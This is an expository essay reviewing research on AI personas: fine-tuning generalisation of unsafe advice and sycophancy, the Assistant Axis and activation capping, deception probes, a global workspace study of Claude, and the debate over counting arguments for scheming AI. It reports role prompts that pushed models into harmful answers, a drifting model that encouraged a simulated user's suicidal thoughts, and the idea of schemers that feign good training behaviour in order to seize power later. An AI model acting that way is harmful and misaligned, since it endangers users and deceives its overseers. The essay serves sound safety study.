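In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for numbers on which to base a forecast. They fine-tuned five models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on answers that showed one of two traits, either giving unsafe advice or agreeing with users who are wrong. The examples covered a single subject, such as medicine, and the team tested the models on that subject and on others, such as cooking, home repair and cybersecurity.

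Another language model judged each answer, and the trait's rate in that subject was the share of answers that showed it. The team left out any test in which a quarter or more of the answers were gibberish. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings to produce many versions of each model, from barely affected to thoroughly corrupted.

Plotted directly, rates squeezed between 0 and 100% tend to follow a curve. Mukherjee and colleagues straightened it with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The relation they found is

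Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time should give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. The forecast for repair advice rises to 54% when the medical rate is 84%, and to about 76% when it is 98%.

For each pair of subjects, all five models fell close to one line. In the 14 pairs the paper presents first, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line, so a developer who used them to reduce unsafe repair advice would mostly do so by teaching the medical lesson less well.

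Language models process text in a stack of layers, and the choice of which layers to fine-tune did change the slope. Fine-tuning only the last three layers spread unsafe advice less than fine-tuning only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. The team also compared versions that had learned the medical or sports lesson equally well. Where both gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training subject, fine-tuning the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of 28 percentage points. Across all matched versions, including the many that had learned little, the median difference was only 2 points.

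The choice of layers made almost no difference for the trait of agreeing with mistaken users. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture, after the fact, that this trait spreads so easily that new subjects behave like the training subject.

### Where the line fails

The paper's real forecasts come from leaving out one model, fitting the line to the other four, and using the omitted model's rate in the training subject to predict its rate outside that subject.

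| | Unsafe advice | Agreeing with mistaken users |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with one model left out | 50 | 40 |
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with R² below zero | 7 | 0 |
| Median R² with a whole family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. An R² below zero means the forecast did worse than guessing the missing model's own average every time. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody would know that average in advance. The worst result was for OLMo-3, an open model that the team had trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking. Its R² was −6.81, partly because its cooking answers hardly varied, and the forecasts were off by about 14 points. OLMo-3's slope from sports to medicine was also low, at 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

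The impressive figure for agreement needs to be compared with a simpler method. If this trait appears at nearly the same rate in every subject, a forecaster could do without the formula and predict that the new rate will equal the old one. The paper doesn't report how well that rule would do. Unsafe advice is harder to predict because its rates differ between subjects, so the result there is clearer evidence that the formula is useful.

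The rate of unsafe answers depends on the judge. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied the scoring rules of Betley and colleagues to 547,156 of the same answers, the share classed as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The relation was still linear, but a line fitted to one judge's rates would badly mispredict the other's.

The regularity also probably has little to do with character. In 2021, other researchers had found the same kind of line for the accuracy of image classifiers and similar systems. When the team fine-tuned a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, its accuracy on new material also followed roughly straight lines, and changing later layers again gave a shallower slope. The regularity may describe how anything a model learns in fine-tuning, including recklessness and reading comprehension, carries over to new material.

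This wouldn't make the forecasts less useful. A developer who finds that a new model gives bad medical advice 40% of the time can estimate how often it will give bad repair advice without testing for it, as long as someone has already measured other models on both subjects. The slope in the formula has to come from those measurements. The subjects for unsafe advice were also much alike, since all of them involved ordinary people asking what to do. The researchers who were surprised by Betley and colleagues' results faced a harder problem. They would have had to suspect a connection between insecure code and hostility to humans before anyone had thought to measure it.

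## What a model's internal activations show about the axes

A connection like the one between insecure code and hostility to humans is hard to guess from a model's answers, but it might be visible in the model's internal activity. Researchers who have the model's weights can record this activity while the model answers and draw a map from the recordings instead of from test scores. They can also change the activity and see whether the answers change, as the intervention test requires.

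### Characters as points

As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand give a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. To find the point for a character, such as a pirate, researchers tell the model to play that character, record the activations over many answers, and average them. If every character answers the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels out, and the difference between two averages should mostly reflect which character is speaking.

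Suppose a model had only two activations, and their averages were (9, 5) for a consultant, (8, 4) for a reviewer, (2, 5) for a ghost and (1, 4) for a bard. The characters differ by up to 8 on the first activation and only 1 on the second, so principal component analysis would put the first axis almost exactly along the first activation.

*The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues, does this with Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose weights anyone can download. The team used another language model to create 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and hive, with five prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role.

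The team then used a language model to rate how fully each answer kept to its role. Where there were enough examples, they averaged the activations separately for answers that fully adopted the role and answers in which the model played along but still called itself an AI. This gave 377 to 463 points per model. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among these points.

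### The first axis and the ones after it

Bards, ghosts and tricksters are at one end of the first axis, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other. The team also recorded each model as its default Assistant, without a role. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each axis are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearest end of the first axis, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The first axis therefore seems to measure how far a model is from its usual character.

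Researchers can compare different models by how the roles line up along each axis. The activations themselves can't be compared directly, because the thousandth number in Qwen's activations doesn't correspond to the thousandth in Llama's.

| Axis | Correlation between Qwen and Llama | Correlation between Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
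| Third | 0.56 | near zero |

Qwen, Llama and Gemma clearly share only the first axis. The second axis runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic characters in Gemma. The team put question marks after its names for the third axis.

This agreement among the three models is more encouraging than the record of factor analysis on test scores. But all three played the same roles and answered the same questions, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the axis would appear with a different set. The method also made such an axis likely. Some data points came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI and others from answers in which it had stopped, so the data already varied in how closely the model resembled the Assistant.

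The team repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. The first axis again ran from traits expected of the Assistant, such as calm and methodical, to traits such as flippant and bitter. This is better evidence because the list was different.

Lu and colleagues warn that the first component may not have this meaning in every model. They therefore define the Assistant Axis separately by subtracting the average of all the fully played roles from the average for the default Assistant. In the middle layer of each model, this axis points in a similar direction to the first component (a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

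The axis may predate assistant training. Gemma's base model, the raw text predictor from before that training, produced nearly the same components when it processed the trained model's answers. The team also pushed two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. Assistant training may therefore build on a type of helpful professional that the model had already learned from its training text.

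### Pushing a model along the axis

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. If the Assistant Axis only reflected a model's character without influencing it, steering along the axis should have no particular effect on that character.

Lu and colleagues gave models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher and lawyer, and pushed their activations away from the Assistant. Normally the models adopted these roles while still describing themselves as language models. With the push, they were more likely to stop describing themselves that way. Qwen, playing an economist, gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Gemma more often invented nonhuman identities, and Llama invented human and nonhuman ones about equally. A stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

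The team also used prompts that ask a model to play someone who would go along with harmful requests. These prompts produced harmful answers in 65 to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when the models received the requests alone. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. In most cases the models still discussed the topic but moved to something harmless.

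A constant push also affects a model that is already behaving well. To avoid this, the team developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, and subtracting −2 moves the model up to 5. If it is at 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

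The team capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the threshold τ close to the Assistant's usual position. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, so a model that had given them to 70% of the requests would still give them to about 28%. The models did no worse overall on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The reduction may be smaller in practice, because the team chose these settings after comparing many others on the same kinds of requests and tests. None of the four tests is mainly about fiction, and a novelist who wants a convincing villain might find a capped model less useful. Still, this axis does much better on the intervention test than the Big Five did, because intervening on it changed the behaviour its name suggests and left unrelated abilities largely intact.

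### Drift during a conversation

A model can also move along the axis without anyone steering it. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, and studied it by having other language models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the subject was emotional problems or the nature of AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three language models played the user.

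In one conversation, Llama drifted while a simulated user in distress withdrew from other people, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. A few conversations like this help illustrate the behaviour, but they don't show how often real users would encounter it.

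The position depended mostly on what the user had just written, although "drift" suggests a slow slide. The team could predict the position of the next answer from the content of the latest message alone, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, but could hardly predict the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). The movement was also reversible. After a prompt had made Qwen take on the role of a dealer in inside information, a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back towards the Assistant, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

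The baseline test is therefore important for the axis. If the user's message predicts the model's position on the axis, and that position predicts misconduct, a monitor that used only the message might forecast misconduct as well as one that used activations. Activations would be worth recording if they gave warning when the text showed no sign of misconduct. Researchers would have to compare the two kinds of monitor on the same conversations to find out.

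### Angels and demons

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position predicts what it will do next. They combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The model's position during its opening answer correlated with the share of later answers that were harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15 to 27% of the variation in that share.

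Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but the results of openings further away were much harder to predict. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A developer could therefore use the axis to recognise when a model is probably safe, but would need another axis to separate harmless characters from dangerous ones. The later components are not an obvious choice, since they vary between models.

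The components of persona space also account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations when the models give ordinary answers. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of what the models are writing. As steering showed, a direction can account for little of the variation and still have a large effect on behaviour, so a low share alone is not a serious objection.

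The choice of models is a bigger limitation. All three were of moderate size, none was a frontier model, and none reasoned in a chain of thought before answering. Each dot also represents a model at one moment in a conversation, not the model as a whole.

### Forecasting what training will do

A map built from a model's activations could be most valuable before the model misbehaves. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, starts with single traits instead of a list of characters. It turns a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, into a direction in a model's activations. *The Assistant Axis*, which builds on this work, reports that such directions can reveal shifts in character caused by fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also propose steering a model during training to prevent these shifts.

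To predict a shift rather than measure it after training, a developer would pass the training examples through the model beforehand and compare their position with that of the answers the model would have written itself. If the examples average 7 on the direction for sycophancy and the model's own answers average 4, the developer would predict that training on the examples will make the model more sycophantic, and that a set averaging 5 would have a smaller effect. Measuring the model again after training would show whether either prediction was wrong.

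Emergent misalignment would be a hard test of this method. Code with security holes doesn't mention humanity, so a direction for malice would have to detect something in the code before any fine-tuning. If it did, it could in principle flag a subject that nobody had thought to test, which the straight lines that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted cannot do.

### Straight lines and curved surfaces

Steering and averaging both treat persona space as flat. But the points that represent characters might lie on a curved surface, with nothing meaningful in the space between its folds. Straight-line distance between characters could then mislead, as the straight line from London to Sydney goes through the Earth and is shorter than any route along the surface.

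In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether distance along such a surface better predicts behaviour. They used activations from three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to place about 2,000 personas. They estimate that the personas vary along 15 to 23 dimensions, compared with five in the Big Five.

Their measure differs from a straight line in two ways. It moves only in short steps between neighbouring personas, which keeps the path in regions that personas occupy. It also counts a step as longer if it goes in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ. The length of a step is

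√(Σ dₐ² / λₐ)

where dₐ is how far the step goes in direction a and λₐ is how much the neighbouring personas vary in that direction. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to λₐ.) If λ is 4, a step of 2 has length 1. If λ is 1, the same step has length 2.

To measure behaviour, Xu and colleagues had the models answer 150 questions about concrete situations while playing each persona. They assembled 10,000 sets of three personas in which the first behaved much more like the second than like the third. A distance measure is right about a set if the first persona is also closer to the second than to the third by that measure. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

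| Distance measure | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, directions rescaled | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Path between neighbours | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Path between neighbours, directions rescaled | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

In Llama, rescaling alone adds 2.2 points, following a path alone adds 3.7, and both together add 6.1. So a flat map with better scales, without any curvature, gives about a third of the improvement. The full measure also beat the straight line by about 5 points on the multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't depend on how the team compared long written answers.

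The scale on this kind of map comes from the data, whereas the scale on figurative maps was arbitrary, and a better scale predicts behaviour more accurately. Nearness on the map is therefore evidence of similar behaviour, but only weak evidence. The best measure got about a third of the sets wrong, even though the third persona in each set behaved at least three times as differently from the first as the second did.

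The curved path also helped with steering. When Xu and colleagues blended two personas along it, three raters gave the dialogues an average of 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.41 for blends along a straight line. The advantage was greatest for pairs where the path bent most, and the two methods were about equal where it was nearly straight. This may help explain why strong pushes along the Assistant Axis produced such odd prose. A short straight push may stay close to the surface, while a long one may leave the region occupied by recognisable characters.

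### Detectors that have to work on new data

Some researchers train probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether, say, the model is deceiving the user. A probe can do well on its training data and fail on another dataset. If most of the deceptive examples in training were about finance, the probe may have learned to detect finance rather than deception.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on a model's position in a small persona space instead of on its full activations. For the deception space, they recorded a model playing eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, along with the default assistant. For the sycophancy space, they used five flatterers or people-pleasers and five critics or sceptics. They kept the first three components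 of each space, so each probe received three numbers.

They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using five datasets for deception and five for sycophancy. The persona coordinates improved the results for most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had transferred badly. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the coordinates sometimes made results worse. A probe with only three inputs loses information that would help on familiar data, but it also has fewer ways to fit patterns that hold only in its training dataset.

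Using a small number of inputs might help whatever the inputs are, so Mahadik and Skapars also compared persona coordinates with random directions and with the main components of the datasets. The improvement counts as evidence for a map of characters only if persona coordinates beat these controls as well as the full activations.

In both spaces, the first component cleanly separated harmful characters from harmless ones. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen two opposed groups, and the largest difference in the data was likely to be the one between them. The same component also detected deception or sycophancy better than chance, without further training, in datasets the researchers hadn't used to build it, which is more informative.

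The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters reflect distinct states in the model or result from how they built the axis. They tested only two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and some of their test sets had 40 or fewer examples.

### What activations can say about consciousness

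Researchers can check axes like honesty against behaviour. It is much less clear how internal evidence could inform an axis such as capacity for consciousness, on which Shanahan places minds by judgement. The most relevant experiments are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of its Claude models.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) looks in language models for something similar to conscious access in people. It gives the example of a reader who doesn't notice her brain adjusting her posture but can describe and reason about a plan to go shopping. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from.

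Gurnee and colleagues began with what a model is ready to say. For each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, they found the direction in its activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. At each layer, they average

∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

which is how much a small change in the activations at that layer alters the activations at the last layer, where the model chooses its words. They call the combinations of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

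In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before Claude answered, and when they swapped it for the direction for "rugby", Claude named rugby. To check that the J-space was special, they split Claude's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they made a change of the same size to the rest.

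The effects were also selective. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" as it processed a Spanish passage. Claude then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the language's word for hello, but still continued the passage in Spanish. The replacement changed Claude's deliberate answers about the language but not its automatic skill of writing it. This result meets the intervention test, and it is good evidence that some of a model's representations are available for reporting and reasoning while most are not.

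Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues disagree in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* about how far the finding bears on that question. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of information is the same thing as having it enter the workspace. On that view, the experiments are direct evidence about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between Claude and humans, since Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events, and none of the self-sustaining loops of activity found in brains.

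Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish access from subjective experience. They point out that scientists developed theories like this one mainly to tell conscious states from unconscious ones in people, so the theories can leave out anything those states share, such as a living brain. A workspace might therefore be enough for experience in a person but not in a computer. They also think the evidence for a set of accessible representations is stronger than the evidence that these form a single workspace. They think the results justify a modest increase in the probability that language models have experiences.

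Two people could therefore accept every measurement in the study and place Claude at opposite ends of the axis. Someone who accepts the theory as Dehaene and Naccache state it has a reason to move Claude up, while someone who thinks experience requires living cells will leave it at zero, whatever its activations show. The experiments help place Claude on the axis only when combined with a theory of consciousness. They can't establish that theory, because both people expect the same results from a workspace in a computer.

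Even if the theory is correct, Claude would have no definite position relative to an octopus. The method detects representations that a model is ready to put into words, and an octopus has none. A scientist would need a different test for each, and a reason to believe both tests measured the same quality.

### What would count against an axis

The persona maps have the same restriction, but more severely. They show only characters that one model can play, so they can't include an actual chimpanzee or chess program. An "octopus" on such a map would be the model's impression of an octopus, assembled from human writing, so we would learn about the model by moving towards it, but nothing about octopuses.

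A character's position may leave out something important that the model represents while playing it. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude take on 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. At the start of its turn, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" were often prominent in the J-space, but not when Claude answered as itself. The base model showed no such pattern. Claude seems to represent that the character it is playing differs from its usual one.

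Within these limits, an axis can fail a test. Suppose another team compiled a new list of roles, computed the Assistant Axis from it, and pushed a model equally far along that axis and several other directions. If the other pushes changed the model's description of itself and its harmful answers just as much, there would be no reason to single out that direction as the Assistant Axis. The axis would also fail if a push that reduced harmful answers always reduced performance in mathematics and general knowledge to the same degree, because the push would then just be making the model worse at everything.

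The axis measures a persona's distance from the Assistant, not its goodness, so a harmless angel persona far from the Assistant doesn't refute it. A model that stayed at the Assistant end while regularly claiming to have grown up in São Paulo would be a counterexample.

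## Whether the space of possible minds says anything about future AI

Persona maps cover only the characters an existing model can play. Some writers want to use a map to draw conclusions about AI systems that nobody has built yet, and they start from how large the space of possible minds is.

### Humans as a dot

The best-known picture of the space of possible minds comes from *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It shows a sphere of all possible minds, with all humans inside a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people in some sense. A larger region contains the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, where Yudkowsky puts natural selection.

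His main moral is to be cautious about generalizing over all possible minds. He considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim that all of them do something, or that none do, has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, because one exception refutes it. He adds that people who predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place generally get a wrong, anthropomorphic answer.

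This supports the conclusion that we shouldn't assume an AI will resemble us. That conclusion requires only that an AI unlike us is possible, so we don't need to estimate how likely one is.

A stronger conclusion is that an AI probably won't share our values. A wiki entry at the AI Alignment Forum suggests something similar when it says we can't expect a "random alien or AI" to have the emotions and senses that humans have in common. Picking a mind at random requires a probability for each region of the space, which the diagram doesn't give. We can't infer those probabilities from the sizes of the regions either. Sea covers about 70% of the Earth's surface, but a house doesn't have a 70% chance of being in the sea, because people choose where to build.

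### The same minds on different scales

Giving every mind an equal chance, the obvious way to get probabilities, is difficult because there are infinitely many possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014) shows this in *The Universe of Minds*, although for a different purpose. He treats minds as programs, so that a whole number can stand for each one. Someone could copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the favourite to N + 1, then N + 2, and so on without end.

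A friendly mind and an unfriendly mind each produce an infinite family in this way. The two families are the same size because their members can be paired one to one. The minds on an infinite list also can't all be equally probable, because their probabilities must add up to 1. The total would be zero if each probability were zero, and would exceed 1 if each were the same positive number.

Limiting the space doesn't solve the problem, because the estimated share of friendly minds depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose minds differ only in a quantity x between 0 and 1, and those with x below 0.5 are friendly. Someone who treats every value of x as equally likely will conclude that half of all minds are friendly. If she instead measures the same minds by y = x² and treats every value of y as equally likely, she will conclude that only a quarter are friendly, because the friendly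 ones have y below 0.25.

| Scale treated as uniform | Friendly minds lie below | Share that is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.71 | 71% |
| x | 0.5 | 50% |
| x² | 0.25 | 25% |
| x¹⁰ | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The minds are the same in every row. Stretching an axis evenly would keep the shares the same, as it does for Raup's shells, but squaring changes them because it stretches some parts of the axis more than others.

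The researchers could settle their disagreement by finding out how the minds are made. If the process makes every value of x equally likely, y has the density 1/(2√y), which is highest near zero. The chance that y is below 0.25 is then √0.25, or one half, so both scales give the same answer.

A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes the point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The chance depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random in the disk. The post compares this to the Mercator projection, on which Greenland looks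 almost as large as Africa.

### Counting schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a careful statement of the counting argument, which infers what a built mind will be like from the share of possible minds that are like that. His subject is scheming, meaning that an AI performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. He imagines developers who reward a model for getting gold coins, and argues roughly as follows:

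1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want the coins, or something that goes very closely with getting them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because good performance now would help it pursue any of these later.
3. Among models that earn high reward, there are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers.
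4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming is a good strategy, which Carlsmith doubts in places. For instance, training might keep changing a schemer's goal even when the schemer performs well. He also admits in a footnote that the space of goals is poorly defined and seems infinite, so the word "more" requires a measure, a rule that gives each region of the space a weight.

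The probability enters between the third and fourth steps, and Carlsmith doesn't trust the inference in its strict form. Suppose Bob ate out in his neighbourhood, which has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, but if he prefers Mexican food, he may have gone to a Mexican restaurant. Someone who doesn't know his taste might do better to divide the probability evenly between cuisines than between restaurants.

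Counting also ignores how strongly training selects. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, yet factories build cars. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals, about 10³⁰, for every other goal. If each step of training can cut the set of remaining goals at least in half, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run might have more than a million. (He invented the ratio, and the million is an informal estimate.)

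But the steps help only if they remove schemers and keep the rest. A schemer performs well on purpose, so rewarding performance won't remove it unless scheming makes it perform worse. Carlsmith thinks it may, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plans and about when it could safely stop pretending.

He is left with what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid this, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal". Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and has had standard training on varied, long tasks.

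### The same argument applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that has learned to add must give particular answers to sums that were not in its training examples, whereas one that has only memorised those examples can give any answers to other sums. There are therefore far more networks of the second kind, so by the parodied reasoning, training should produce memorisers.

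Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible functions from pairs to answers has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers for nearly all the other pairs, but real networks trained on this problem learn to handle new sums.

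Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope support this with work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and their parameters were usually close to those of networks that did well on both. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions and reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

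The parody convincingly shows that the number of functions that fit the data is a very poor guide to which one training will find. But Belrose and Pope then estimate the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and the failure of one argument for scheming can't justify so low a number.

Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it could escape. They also doubt that goals are the right things to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested assigning equal probabilities only to the more fundamental of two quantities, meaning the one that explains the other. Belrose and Pope reject even this rule, but argue that counting goals would break it. In their view, an AI learns many habits that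 depend on context, and people may then sum these up as a goal. The habits would then be more fundamental than the goal.

### Weights from training

A good reply in the discussion beneath their essay is that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. Suppose a network has ten parameters, each either on or off, which gives 1,024 settings. If a function needs only three of them in particular positions, the other seven can be on or off, so 2⁷ = 128 settings produce it. Only 2² = 4 settings produce a function that needs eight in particular positions. A randomly chosen setting is therefore 32 times as likely to produce the simpler function, even though each is a single function.

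With weights like these, a defender of the counting argument can still expect networks to learn addition, because the rule for adding is much simpler than a huge table of arbitrary answers. The parody then works only against an unweighted count.

The drawback of this rescue is that the argument now depends mostly on the weights. Another commenter gives the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The number of wrong answers doesn't matter when the evidence makes most of them very improbable.

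It is also unclear whether the weights favour schemers or non-schemers. A schemer can have a very simple goal, while a goal like helpfulness may take longer to specify, so a preference for short descriptions could favour schemers. But a schemer saves little by not having honesty or human values as its goal, because it needs detailed concepts of both anyway. A preference for less computation would count against schemers, because deceiving people takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith guesses that the effect of computation is substantially larger than the effect of description length.

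Defenders also say that memorising sums and scheming are different problems. They are asking about an AI that already understands its training and can plan, and they say almost any goal would give such an AI a reason to answer correctly. This explains why many goals would survive training, but not how likely training is to produce each of them.

The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*. One commenter replied that friendly minds would be rare on almost any scale, unless someone deliberately built information about human values into the scale. This is the best reply to the example with x and y, in which friendly minds were very rare only on a strange scale such as x¹⁰. The post's author answered that the commenter was now counting scales instead of minds, and had no better reason to treat all scales as equally likely than to treat all minds that way.

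The author then argued that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs. But it isn't very hard for a selection process to produce legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AI systems that won't kill us, and we can't find out by counting sequences or minds.

By the end, the author and the commenter nearly agreed. The author accepted that a count gives some evidence, but less the more it differs from how developers actually train systems. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the starting odds. As an illustration, he made up odds of 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ for a random network and had them rise to about 50% after two stages of training. If training can change the odds that much, we can learn almost nothing from the starting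 odds about the AI that developers will end up with.

### Whether training data keep AI close to us

Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that the size of mind space is misleading because real intelligences probably occupy a much smaller and less diverse part of it. Yudkowsky says that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Both claims could be true, since Yudkowsky's is about possible designs and Pope's is about the ones that exist or soon will.

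Training data could keep AI systems in a small region of mind space. Belrose and Pope argue that training shapes virtually all AI systems to imitate some set of data. Language models train mostly on human writing, and the personas they learn from it are consistent with Pope's view.

But a mind can be close to humans without being friendly to them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) argues that the odd AI behaviour some writers call alien is distinctly human, citing Hitler's antisemitism as an example. This supports Pope's view of where AI systems lie on the map, but a system that imitated Hitler would be close to humans and still dangerous. Pope's argument also weakens if developers rely less on human text and more on rewarding whatever gets results.

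### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, 2026).

Their reasoning draws more on training than the 2008 diagram did. An online supplement to the book, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than ...*, gives the hypothetical example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may end up caring about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, or more likely a mixture of many such things. All of these lead to a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI is smarter and has more options. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet few people donate to sperm and egg banks.

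The barn example is a good argument that behaviour in training doesn't reveal what an AI wants. It shows that we may be unable to predict the AI's preferences, but "vanishingly unlikely" is itself a confident prediction. *IABIED Book Review* defends this confidence by comparing it to a lottery, where we don't know which number will win but can be almost certain that it won't be ours. Lottery organisers make sure that every ticket has the same chance. The comparison assumes that something similar is true of an AI's possible preferences, which is what needs to be proved.

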